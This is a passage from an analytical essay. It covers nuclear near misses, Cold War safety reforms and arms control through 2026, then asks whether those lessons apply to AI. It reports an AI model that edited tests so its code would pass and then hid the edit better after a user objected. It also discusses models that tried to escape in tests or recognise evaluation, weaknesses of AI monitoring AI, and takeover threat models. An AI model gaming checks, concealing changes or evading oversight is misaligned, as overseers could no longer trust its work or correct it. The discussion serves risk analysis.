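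| Warheads redesigned for crashes and fires, from 1977 | Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule | 9 years after Thule | Strong |
| Accidents agreement, 1971 | Accidents of the 1960s | Nearly 4 years after Thule | Weak |
| Reagan's turn towards negotiation, 1984 | Able Archer 83 | 2 months | Disputed |

### Changes after the Cuban missile crisis

During the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev's private letter of 26 October 1962 took nearly twelve hours to reach Kennedy in full. The following June, the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, which opened in August. The United States had already included better communications in its disarmament proposals before the crisis, so the crisis led to agreement on an existing idea. In June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war, Washington and Moscow used the link to explain what their fleets were doing in the Mediterranean. The link could do little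 about a false alarm that the leaders had not heard of.

The test ban owed less to the crisis. Diplomats had been negotiating one since 1958, largely because of public anger over radioactive fallout, but could not agree on how many inspections each side would allow. After the crisis Kennedy and Khrushchev both wanted an agreement, and they reached one by leaving out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. The treaty reduced fallout and showed that the rivals could negotiate successfully. It did not make any weapon or warning system less likely to fail, and both countries later carried out more tests underground than they had in total before 1963.

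### Locks, bombers and safer warheads

The coded lock, or permissive action link, prevents anyone from arming a weapon without a code held by a higher authority. Its history suggests that it owes more to an inspection than to the early accidents, though it is often listed among their lessons. In late 1960 members of a congressional committee toured NATO bases in Europe and found that little more than an American sentry stood between allied aircrews and American bombs. Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who travelled with them, then pressed for a lock. Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe in June 1962, four months before the Cuban missile crisis. The committee noticed the weakness before anyone exploited it, which is better than learning from a near miss.

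Many officers resisted the locks because a missing code could stop them from firing in a war. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, said the Strategic Air Command set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros and left them that way until 1977. The Air Force has denied this. American missile submarines did not have locks that required a code from outside the submarine until 1997, thirty-five years after Kennedy's order.

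The end of airborne alert is a clearer case. In the 1960s the Strategic Air Command kept about a dozen armed B-52s in the air at all times. In January 1966 one of them collided with its tanker over Palomares, Spain, and its four hydrogen bombs fell. The conventional explosives in two of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium over farmland. McNamara wanted to end the flights, but the Joint Chiefs objected, and he settled for reducing them to about four a day. Two years later a bomber on one of the remaining flights crashed near Thule, and within days the bombers stopped carrying nuclear weapons on these patrols.

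There is unusually good evidence that grounding the armed bombers made a difference. The Pentagon's list of serious American nuclear weapons accidents from 1950 to 1980 has 32 entries. Thirty of them, including Thule, happened by the end of January 1968, or about 1.7 a year. Only two happened in the next nearly thirteen years, about one every six years. The list may be incomplete, and crews were also flying with fewer weapons for other reasons, but a tenfold fall is hard to explain by record-keeping. By 1968, however, the United States also had about a thousand land-based missiles and a fleet of missile submarines, so it lost little by grounding the bombers, though the Joint Chiefs had thought even that loss too great after Palomares.

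The accidents also changed the weapons. In 1968 the Pentagon required that a weapon caught in a crash or fire have no more than one chance in a million of producing a nuclear explosion. Engineers at Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, designed an electrical system to meet the standard. One component blocks current to the detonators until it receives a pattern of pulses that a short circuit is very unlikely to produce. Another fails early in a fire, disabling the weapon before the heat can destroy the first component. Later warheads also used explosives that a crash is much less likely to set off.

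The first bomb with the new electrical system entered service in 1977, sixteen years after Goldsboro, and older weapons stayed in use beside it. Sandia's managers warned the government in 1974 that some of the older weapons aboard alert aircraft needed refitting or retiring. The defence secretary, Dick Cheney, did not take one of the most worrying types, a short-range missile, off the alert bombers until 1990. Eric Schlosser tells this story in his book Command and Control (2013). The government did learn from accidents, but it took almost three decades, and until then safety depended partly on no bomber fire reaching the older weapons.

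### Agreements with Moscow

In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to maintain and improve their safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They also agreed to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation, and to give advance notice of missile tests that would fly beyond their own territory towards the other country. The agreement followed the accidents of the 1960s, but it came out of the first strategic arms talks, which began in 1969 for other reasons. No single incident seems to have been necessary for it. The agreement also did not work especially smoothly. After NORAD's false alarm of November 1979 leaked to the press, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter to complain of the danger.

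Reagan's change of tone came sooner after a near miss. On 18 November 1983, a week after Able Archer, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone should reassure them. In January 1984 he gave a conciliatory speech about what ordinary Americans and Russians had in common. The political scientist Beth Fischer has argued that the war scare caused this reversal.

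Other dates make that doubtful. Reagan had already said in a radio address in April 1982 that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. His secretary of state, George Shultz, had been pressing for talks since early 1983. That autumn Reagan also watched The Day After, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and received a briefing on the American war plan. Intelligence reports about a Soviet war scare reached him in 1984, after the speech. Able Archer may have strengthened a view he was already forming, but little followed until Gorbachev took power in 1985. The treaty banning intermediate-range missiles came in December 1987.

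### What organisations did with their failures

Most of these successes involved accidents the public could see or crises the leaders had lived through. In The Limits of Safety, Scott Sagan examined incidents that stayed inside the armed forces and found much less learning. He argued that this was because the causes of incidents were often ambiguous, commanders had careers and budgets to protect, blaming an operator was easier than questioning a whole system, and secrecy kept units from hearing about each other's mistakes.

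Sagan's most troubling example comes from Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. During the Cuban missile crisis, officers there hurried the first Minuteman missiles into service and broke the safety rules by rigging the equipment so that they could launch the missiles without the usual outside control. According to Sagan, when investigators came after the crisis, someone altered the evidence to hide this from higher authorities, who could not correct a violation they did not know about.

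At NORAD, the lesson of an early false alarm did not last. On 28 October 1962 a radar station in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. Operators had been running a test tape of such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. Seventeen years later a training scenario got into the live warning system again. NORAD then built a separate facility for tests, which solved the problem with the tapes. But a more general fault remained, because a single failure between the sensors and the command posts could still produce a false warning of an attack. A faulty chip did so less than seven months later. Engineers added better checks for corrupted messages only after that.

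Defenders of the armed forces can fairly say that both repairs were sensible and that neither fault is known to have caused another public scare. NORAD stopped publishing alarm figures in the mid-1980s, so they can't show how many alarms followed the repairs.

The repairs also left launch on warning in place, and the United States kept it even after the Norwegian rocket of 1995. In 2000 the American and Russian presidents agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would share early-warning data. The centre might have resolved an alarm like the Norwegian one in minutes, but it never opened. Governments seem to have accepted safety measures fairly readily when these barely reduced their ability to fire, while measures that might slow a deliberate launch met resistance for decades, as the coded locks did, or were never adopted.

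Publicity helps turn close calls into reforms. When a crew flew six nuclear-armed missiles across the United States by mistake in 2007, the press found out within days. In June 2008 the defence secretary, Robert Gates, removed the Air Force's civilian and military heads, and in 2009 the Air Force created a new command for its nuclear forces. Even so, in 2014 the Air Force suspended dozens of missile officers at its Malmstrom base over cheating on proficiency tests.

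### How people read a near miss

Secrecy and self-interest can keep organisations from learning, but Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University's business school have found that people with nothing to hide also misread near misses. The two researchers study near misses in which chance averted disaster.

In one experiment from *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students, NASA employees and contractors rated a fictional manager of a spacecraft project. Under time pressure, the manager had skipped an investigation of a possible design flaw. Some participants read that the mission went well, others that the flaw caused a problem but the craft kept working because of the way it happened to face the sun, and a third group that the craft was lost. The manager's decisions were the same in all three versions, but participants rated him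 about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and much higher in both cases than after the loss.

Another experiment put participants in charge of a rover on Mars. A severe storm was very likely, and driving through it carried a 40 per cent chance of catastrophic wheel failure. Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the failure data, but told only one group that the rover had come through earlier storms. They later reported in the Harvard Business Review that about 75 per cent of this group chose to drive on, compared with 13 per cent of the others.

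Some of that difference could be reasonable. Suppose a participant is 80 per cent sure of the 40 per cent figure but thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the rover is much tougher and has only a 5 per cent chance of failure. Her overall estimate of the risk is 33 per cent. If she learns that the rover has survived three storms, her estimate should fall to about 23 per cent. Rohin Shah's argument that some unknown filter kept nuclear failures small has the same form. But the rover's drivers in both groups said that the risk was 40 per cent, so those who knew about the earlier storms were more comfortable with the danger even though they did not think it was smaller.

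The way a near miss is described can reverse its effect. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) presented people with different levels of real expertise with decisions about evacuating a house before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and running a deep-water oil rig. When participants saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not occur (a "resilient" near miss), they underestimated the next danger and took more risks. When they saw it as a disaster that almost happened (a "vulnerable" near miss), they were more willing to take precautions. The researchers point out on PreventionWeb, a website about disaster risk, that almost any near miss can be seen either way.

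Evidence from outside the laboratory is more mixed. *Risk perceptions and mitigation behaviors of residents following a near-miss wildfire* compared people's answers before and after a fire that spared them. They thought the risk was lower afterwards, yet they were more inclined to take nine precautions. A near miss can apparently make people feel safer and also more willing to act, although they may not follow through on intentions such as clearing brush from around a house.

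These experiments bear on nuclear forces only indirectly. A participant makes one choice alone, with no career at stake, whereas an air force has investigators, safety engineers and years to think. Those people can correct a first impression, as Sandia's engineers did. But the spacecraft result is still a concern for a military organisation, because commanders also decide promotions based on results, and NASA's own staff were as forgiving as the students. The Goldsboro crash drew both interpretations. The Air Force assured the public in 1961 that there had been no danger of a nuclear explosion, while a 1969 Sandia review, kept secret until 2013, treated the crash as a narrow escape.

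McDermott points out that nuclear commanders also get very little feedback on their judgements. Chatham House recommends a premortem, an exercise in which a group imagines that a weapon has gone off by accident and works backwards to the likely causes. This gets people to think about a near-disaster without waiting for one to happen.

### Arms control since February 2026

Premise 2, that humanity avoided nuclear war, is true so far. But the weapons still exist, and governments can stop applying what they learned.

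New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, with up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026). The pandemic halted the inspections in 2020, and the war in Ukraine prevented their return. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but kept to the limits, according to Drozdenko's *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now* (2026). For the first time since 1972, no treaty caps strategic nuclear weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

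The limits lapsed mainly through neglect. In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe them informally for another year. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that President Trump called this a "good idea", but his government never formally replied. Russia's foreign minister said afterwards that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. An American official said the United States had reserve warheads it could deploy, and China refused to join any talks on reductions.

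Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and repeated the statement Reagan and Gorbachev adopted in 1985 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". According to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), the three leaders' statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals or managing risks. Daryl Kimball, in Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), calls the result useful but "woefully insufficient". The three countries have held a formal dialogue on nuclear matters with Britain and France since 2010, without tangible results on arms control.

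The measures against accidents and misunderstanding have lasted better than the limits on numbers of weapons. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* notes that Washington and Moscow still carry out a range of these Cold War measures, including risk reduction centres staffed around the clock. On 11 September 2001, the American centre used its link to assure the Kremlin that the US defensive alert was not aimed at Russia. In November 2024, Russia used the same channel to warn the United States about half an hour before it fired a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. American radar crews therefore knew what to expect, unlike the Russian crews in 1995.

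China has few such agreements with Russia and hardly any with the United States. On 6 July 2026 it tested a nuclear-capable missile from a submarine in the Pacific. According to Bloomberg's *US Criticizes China Over Nuclear Missile Test in Pacific Ocean* (2026), an American official complained that the countries China had warned got at most two hours' notice, while China insisted that it had given enough. The United States and the Soviet Union began writing rules for such notices in 1971.

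### China's move towards launch on warning

China long kept a small force that it expected to use only after absorbing an attack, so its leaders had little reason to hurry. The Pentagon now thinks China is working towards firing its missiles before an enemy's first strike can detonate. It reports that China has loaded missiles into about 100 silos in its new fields and, in December 2024, test-launched several missiles in quick succession. Liang (2026) points out in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* that China's own policy paper mentions improvements in early warning and "rapid response" but does not confirm that China aims to launch before a strike detonates.

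If the Pentagon is right, China is adopting the policy that made the American and Soviet false alarms so dangerous. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, looked for signs that Chinese planners had learned from those alarms, and found a few. In 2021 a writer in the Chinese army's newspaper cited the alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automatic retaliation, and Xi has agreed with the United States that humans should keep control of nuclear decisions. But humans also controlled the decision to retaliate in 1980 and 1983, and the danger was that they would believe a false report when they had only minutes to check it.

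The American rule is that two physically different kinds of sensor, usually satellites and radar, must both detect an attack. Richter and Tom think China probably lacks an equivalent safeguard, although they admit they can't be very confident about such a secret system. Chinese researchers are more interested in software that quickly combines data from many sensors into one assessment, often with machine learning. This can reduce errors from any single sensor, but it also gives all of them a shared point of failure. An officer who sees only the combined assessment may have no separate source to check it against, as American officers had in 1979. Richter and Tom also cite a review of 904 Chinese technical papers on artificial intelligence, in which researchers worried mainly about missing a real attack.

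### Nuclear threats in recent wars

Russia has repeatedly threatened to use nuclear weapons since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, although specialists disagree about how many of its statements count as threats. In November 2024 it revised its published doctrine to widen the circumstances in which it might use them. In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought for four days with missiles, drones and aircraft. Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons, but the defence minister then denied that any meeting had taken place.

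No one used a nuclear weapon in either war. Western governments gradually sent Ukraine weapons that they had at first withheld for fear of escalation, and no nuclear attack followed. They may have correctly learned that the threats were mostly bluff and their fear was exaggerated, or they may have grown comfortable with a risk that had not changed. McDermott warns that past success does not guarantee that deterrence will hold, and that the first-hand memory of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which has helped to restrain leaders, is fading.

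## Which conditions of nuclear survival hold for AI

Someone who is sure why nuclear war never came may still doubt that the reason applies to AI. Such sceptics reject premise 4, the claim that AI resembles nuclear weapons in the respects that matter. The best known are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group. In their 2025 book, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, they argue that everyone will die if anyone uses methods like today's to build superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than people at every mental task.

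### Yudkowsky and Soares on nuclear war

Yudkowsky and Soares say the world has avoided nuclear war because people who saw it heading for destruction "worked hard to change tracks", not because of luck (quoted in Johnson (2026), *Book review of 'If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies'*). This explanation is close to premise 3, but it differs from Karnofsky's picture of flawed institutions that somehow got by. If the world survived because alarm led to deliberate effort, nobody can count on the same response to a danger that most governments have yet to take seriously.

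They therefore treat nuclear history as a model for a ban. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of a proposed treaty bases the first article on that of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Signatories would promise not to develop or deploy superintelligence. They would also have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to enforce the ban on other countries, but they would not have to take such measures themselves.

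They think ordinary caution will fail mainly because people get only one try. Soares explained this to Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment in a podcast, *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025). When a safety method fails in a laboratory today, the AI system still cannot escape, and researchers learn from the failure. Once a system can escape, copy itself and seize resources, the method has to work the first time. The book compares this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot reach afterwards. Soares thinks humanity could solve the problem with three retries.

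According to a critique of the book in Lawfare, the risk depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would actually defeat humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. This is a good objection to the word "everyone" in the book's title. It is a weaker objection to the case against the nuclear analogy, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent can still deny that the nuclear record is a reason to lower that estimate.

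### Leaders who expected to die

Kennedy and Khrushchev expected a nuclear war to kill them or destroy almost everything they governed. Their fear of such a war made both look for a way to avoid one in October 1962.

AI developers would presumably die in a takeover that killed everyone, but they do not expect their work to cause one. A leader had almost nothing to gain from launching missiles, whereas an AI project that goes well could bring enormous wealth and power. Soares told Bateman that many people in the field put the odds at something like 75 per cent success and 25 per cent death, and that nobody would keep a bridge open if it had a one in four chance of collapse. Many of them continue because they think someone else will build advanced AI anyway. Bateman's example is Sam Altman, who helped found OpenAI partly because he did not trust Google with such power.

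Fear of catastrophe can even lead a developer to build advanced AI. She might put the risk of catastrophe at 25 per cent if her company builds it first and at 30 per cent if a less careful rival does. If she is certain the rival will go ahead, building it first improves her own chance of survival. Nuclear states faced similar pressure to act first when they thought an enemy was about to strike. Second-strike forces eased that pressure by making it safe to wait, but AI companies have no equivalent assurance.

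The best reply is that the developer's reasoning fails if her rival is as frightened as she is. Soares points out that nobody gains from being the first to lose control of a superintelligence. Bateman contrasts this with climate change, which might slightly benefit Russia. Self-preservation could therefore restrain leaders over AI much as it did over nuclear weapons, but only if leaders on both sides believed in the danger about as firmly as Kennedy and Khrushchev believed in the danger of nuclear war.

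### The demonstration of 1945

Few people needed an argument to believe that nuclear weapons were dangerous. Johnson, a technical writer, thinks that footage of flattened cities made people respect the bomb and create treaties and hotlines to manage the danger. He finds the dangers in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, such as machines that run so hot that the oceans boil, too abstract to have the same effect. This is one reader's reaction, but it fits the history of the nuclear taboo, which developed around the memory of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

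No disaster has demonstrated the danger of AI as Hiroshima demonstrated that of nuclear weapons. Soares thinks governments show little interest in a treaty mostly because people have not noticed the problem. He cites the ozone layer as a case where governments acted without such a demonstration, banning chlorofluorocarbons before any great disaster had occurred. The example shows that measurements can sometimes persuade governments to act without a catastrophe. But scientists could measure the thinning ozone directly, and manufacturers could develop substitutes for the banned chemicals. The evidence about AI is harder to interpret, and Soares concedes that the systems that tried to escape in laboratory tests may only have been playing a role.

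A limited AI disaster might persuade governments as Hiroshima did, though nobody can arrange for the first disaster to be of a convenient size.

### Weapons that wait for an order

A warhead in a silo does nothing until someone fires it. In accidents such as Goldsboro, a weapon came close to detonating without anyone firing it, but only after a bomber was destroyed. Governments could therefore concentrate on a small number of decisions and the few people authorized to make them.

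An AI system is useful only while it is running. AI agents take many steps that nobody ordered individually, so a misaligned one could do harm during normal operation. Soares expects misalignment because developers grow these systems instead of crafting them. Engineers understand the process that adjusts the numbers inside a model but not the resulting arrangement, much as an animal breeder can work without understanding DNA.

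He gave an example in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). Programmers asked a model, which he thought was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to write code that passed a set of tests. It sometimes edited the tests to make them easier. When a user objected, it apologised, then edited them again and concealed the change better. Anthropic had not intended to build a model that cheated. Engineers have found many faults in warheads, but never one that became harder to detect in response to being found.

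Several critics think Yudkowsky and Soares infer too much from such behaviour. As Johnson reports, the philosopher William MacAskill accuses the book of confusing imperfect alignment, in which a system does not always do what its developers intended, with catastrophic misalignment, in which it actively tries to disempower people. MacAskill also thinks that developers, whom the book compares to evolution, have an advantage over it because they can look inside a model and deliberately shape it. Another reviewer, Nina Panickssery, objects that even if developers cannot specify a system's goals exactly, it will not necessarily pursue an alien goal with limitless dedication.

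These objections are a good reason to doubt that doom is certain. But an AI agent still differs from a warhead in a silo, because even a mostly obedient agent acts without waiting for permission at each step.

### Someone to interrupt the chain

People stopped several nuclear near misses from escalating. Kennedy set aside the plan to bomb the anti-aircraft site in Cuba, and Petrov judged the satellite warning to be false.

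People can also switch off AI systems, at least in principle. Soares pointed out to Clearer Thinking that a reporter whom Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened in 2023 could not unplug it. He thinks the world would be safer if governments installed off switches in every data centre and watched for signs of trouble. But a capable system that wanted to escape would have a reason to behave well until people could no longer switch it off, and some models can already tell when they are being tested.

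There may be more time to respond to an AI takeover than to a nuclear attack. An American president has about ten minutes to respond to a warning of attack, while a takeover could take weeks or months. Noticing the takeover might be the harder problem, because it might not produce a warning as clear as the false alarms that officers saw on their screens in 1979 and 1983.

One remedy is to add a barrier by having AI systems monitor each other. This barrier protects much less if the monitoring system has the same flaw as the system it monitors, which may happen when a company trains both on similar data.

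Bateman suggested that people could deal with an escaped AI system as they deal with a criminal gang or a terrorist group, through surveillance and force. Soares accepted that people might recover from some early losses of control. He worried partly about systems too capable for this to work and partly about how people behave. He said that ten years earlier, others had assured him that nobody would let an advanced AI system onto the internet and that only trained gatekeepers would talk to it. Developers then connected their systems to the internet almost as soon as they could.

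### Uranium and computer chips

Nuclear bombs need enriched uranium or plutonium, which few states could make and inspectors could look for. Bostrom's thought experiment about a bomb made of glass and metal shows how much survival depended on these materials being hard to get. AI comes closer to meeting this condition than the others, because training the most capable models takes large numbers of specialised chips in data centres that can use as much electricity as a small city.

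MIRI's proposed treaty would track computing power much as nuclear inspectors track uranium, by counting the arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. Training runs above 10²² operations would require monitoring, and those above 10²⁴ would be prohibited. For further training of an existing model, the limit would be 10²³. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twenty times the proposed maximum. The treaty would therefore ban training at a scale that companies have been using for years.

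The Non-Proliferation Treaty required less of the states that already had nuclear weapons. The talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* describes a bargain in which those states kept their bombs and the others agreed not to build them in return for access to nuclear power. The treaty has 191 parties, according to the notes to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

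Soares offers a similar exchange, in which countries that gave up the race could still have chatbots, self-driving cars and medical AI, and the United States could let them use its chips remotely. Bateman objected that a freeze would leave the United States ahead, China a little behind and everyone else at the bottom. India has long made much the same complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it never signed.

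Chips are also a less dependable bottleneck than uranium. Physics sets the amount of uranium a bomb needs, but the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls as researchers find better methods. If the computing power needed halved every year (an invented rate), a system that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would fall below MIRI's limit in under seven years. A treaty would have to keep lowering its limits or restrict the research itself. Theft is also a bigger problem than it is with bombs, because someone who steals a trained model can copy it as often as their computers allow.

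### A technology that keeps changing

Nuclear weapons changed rapidly until the early 1960s, with the hydrogen bomb, the intercontinental missile and the missile submarine. After that the pace slowed. The United States still relies on the Minuteman III, a land-based missile it first deployed in 1970. Slow change gave engineers time to correct their mistakes, even when that took decades. It also makes the past a better guide to the future, because the weapons change little from year to year.

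AI is changing far faster. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks by how long they would take a skilled person, and estimates the length that a model can complete half the time. Most of the tasks are in software. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes. Three years after GPT-4's release, METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and put it at 16 hours or more, which is as far as its tasks can reliably measure and more than 250 times as long. These estimates do not show how well a model would do in a messier job, but they do show how different the two systems are. GPT-4 could hardly have taken over if it had tried, so its safe use is weak evidence that much more capable systems will be safe.

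Past safety is weaker evidence of future safety if AI becomes dangerous only above a level of ability that nobody can locate in advance. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that AI systems will never cause a catastrophe and that they will cause one once they pass such a level. Both hypotheses predict ten years without a catastrophe while systems remain below that level, so after those years she should still think them equally likely. If the second hypothesis had instead been a steady risk of 5 per cent a year, the same ten years would have raised her belief in the first from 50 to about 63 per cent.

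Soares makes the same point with a story about choosing a dictator. People who think the candidate can be trusted propose a trial in which he runs a small village for a week, and he behaves very well. This doesn't show that he is decent, because a tyrant who wanted to command the army would have behaved well too.

A rising risk can also look like a small constant one for some time. Suppose the annual risk starts at one in 10,000 and doubles every year. The chance of surviving the first seven years is 98.7 per cent, the same as with a constant annual risk of about 0.18 per cent. If the risk keeps doubling, the chance of surviving the next seven years is about 7 per cent.

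Risk may not rise with ability, since safety methods may improve too. Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking, suggested to Soares that developers control GPT-5 much better than they controlled GPT-3. Soares answered with an analogy to human evolution. Early humans who liked sweet and fatty food ate well and had more children, so an observer could have concluded that they cared about reproduction. But their descendants invented junk food and birth control. He therefore thinks a system's odd failures reveal more about its aims than its usual good behaviour does.

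MacAskill's stronger reply is that gradual progress would let people use each generation of AI to help align the next. If abilities do grow gradually, one generation's failures are decent evidence about the next generation, but weaker evidence about much later systems. Soares doubts that progress has to be gradual, because chimpanzee and human brains are similar, yet only humans have built a civilization. Neither can show whether AI has a similar threshold, where a small change produces a large jump in ability, or where it would be.

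The nuclear record once had this weakness too. By 1950 the world had gone five years without a nuclear war, but the United States had only a few hundred bombs and the Soviet Union had just tested its first. Those years were poor evidence about whether a world with tens of thousands of warheads would avoid nuclear war.

### A failure that people could survive

Most nuclear failures stopped far short of war, and even a war might have ended after a few explosions. Soares accepts that an all-out nuclear war would probably leave survivors, but thinks that a superintelligence remaking the planet for its own ends would not. Yudkowsky had made the point in a 2023 essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, writing that with superhuman AI "you do not get to learn from your mistakes, because you are dead".

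Lindblom's method depends most on being able to learn from mistakes, and the difference between nuclear weapons and AI in this respect is easy to overstate. Nobody could rehearse the Cuban missile crisis, and the survivors of an all-out war would have had little use for the lesson. Deterrence faced what Yudkowsky calls a critical try in every severe crisis, and it succeeded each time. Sceptics can answer that Khrushchev feared death as Kennedy did, and that Kennedy could roughly guess his motives. A developer may have neither advantage with a superintelligence.

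Panickssery also complains that the book skips over failures short of extinction. A misaligned system might make its first attempt too early, get caught and frighten everyone into better precautions. So AI below some level of ability does meet this condition, and people can learn from its failures. Muddling through could work while systems stay below that level, or if people learn enough before any system passes it.

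### Advantages that AI has

AI developers have excellent conditions for learning from mistakes. Baum and colleagues found sixty incidents in the whole nuclear age, while AI systems make mistakes every day in front of millions of users. Developers can often reproduce a failure, change the training and test the system again, which nobody can do with a nuclear crisis.

Plentiful feedback does not guarantee a fix, though. Developers have spent years trying to stop chatbots from inventing facts. Soares guesses that the problem arises because models first learn to predict text. If a lawyer asks for a brief on a point where the model has no cases to cite, a brief with invented cases looks more like a real one than "I don't know" does. Later training has not fully stopped this. When Elon Musk's company tried to make its chatbot Grok less "woke" in 2025, Grok began calling itself MechaHitler.

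Companies also have commercial reasons to want reliable systems, since customers will not pay for an agent that ignores instructions. The Strategic Air Command had no such commercial pressure. But the market rewards behaviour that customers can see and like, including flattery. Some chatbots have encouraged users' delusions, even though the same models could identify this as wrong when asked. The pursuit of profit can also lead developers to remove a trait that makes a system safer. An AI system with little ambition might be fairly safe, but Soares notes that developers quickly train out any reluctance to work.

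The third advantage is that AI can be used for defence. No country has had a reliable defence against a large missile attack, which is why nuclear peace had to depend on threats of retaliation. AI systems can search software for flaws that its owners can then repair, and can monitor other AI systems. Karnofsky's hopes rest largely on uses like these. Defence looks more promising in software than in biology, because a company can repair a program in days, while a vaccine against an engineered disease would take months to make and distribute.

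### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the nuclear comparison for the opposite reason. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI is a normal technology, like electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform society over decades and to remain a tool that people can control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

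They distinguish AI methods from the products that use them and from the adoption of those products. Methods can improve very fast, but they have little effect until people and organisations change their habits. Factories had access to electricity for nearly forty years before productivity rose much, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

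They say adoption is slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. They reviewed about fifty systems that predict what individuals will do, for purposes such as assessing criminal risk, and found that most used decades-old statistical techniques. A newer system shows why institutions are cautious. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had relied partly on doctors already suspecting the disease.

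Hospitals found the problem and could respond to it. Narayanan and Kapoor give a similar example from finance. Automated trading probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices, and the authorities then introduced new curbs such as automatic trading halts. Narayanan and Kapoor base their policy on this kind of successful muddling through. They recommend resilience, which means preparing society to absorb failures and recover from them. They warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

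The evidence for slow adoption is good for hospitals and self-driving cars, where regulators or the fear of lawsuits hold it back. It is weaker for general-purpose agents, which a company can connect to the internet and its own accounts in an afternoon. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree more deeply with Yudkowsky and Soares about where the danger arises. They think it arises mainly in deployment, and they consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent. If a dangerous system could act from inside its developer's data centre, slow adoption by hospitals would offer little protection.

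They describe their forecast as the median outcome and give no probabilities, so someone could agree that a normal future is most likely and still see a one in five chance of something much worse. Many resilience measures, such as better software security and earlier detection of epidemics, would be worth having in either case. But resilience is enough by itself only if people can recover from the first serious failure, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny.

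### Deterrence by sabotage

Some people want to recreate a condition of nuclear survival for AI rather than hope that AI turns out to meet it. The most developed attempt is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They warn that a sudden advance in AI could upset the balance of power and raise the odds of war between great powers.

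Hendrycks and colleagues call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might start with covert cyberattacks and escalate to bombing data centres. Because each state expects this, none gains much from racing ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in roughly this position, since large AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

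The threat is in one respect more credible than that of nuclear retaliation. A state can damage a data centre without killing many people or inviting its own destruction, so its rivals have less reason to think it is bluffing. Soares wants something similar to back up a treaty. He would rely first on a shared understanding of the danger, then on monitoring, then on sabotage, and on force only as a last resort. His model for sabotage is the Stuxnet computer virus, which the United States and Israel reportedly used against Iran's nuclear programme. Bateman pointed out that Stuxnet only delayed Iran, and that both countries later took military action.

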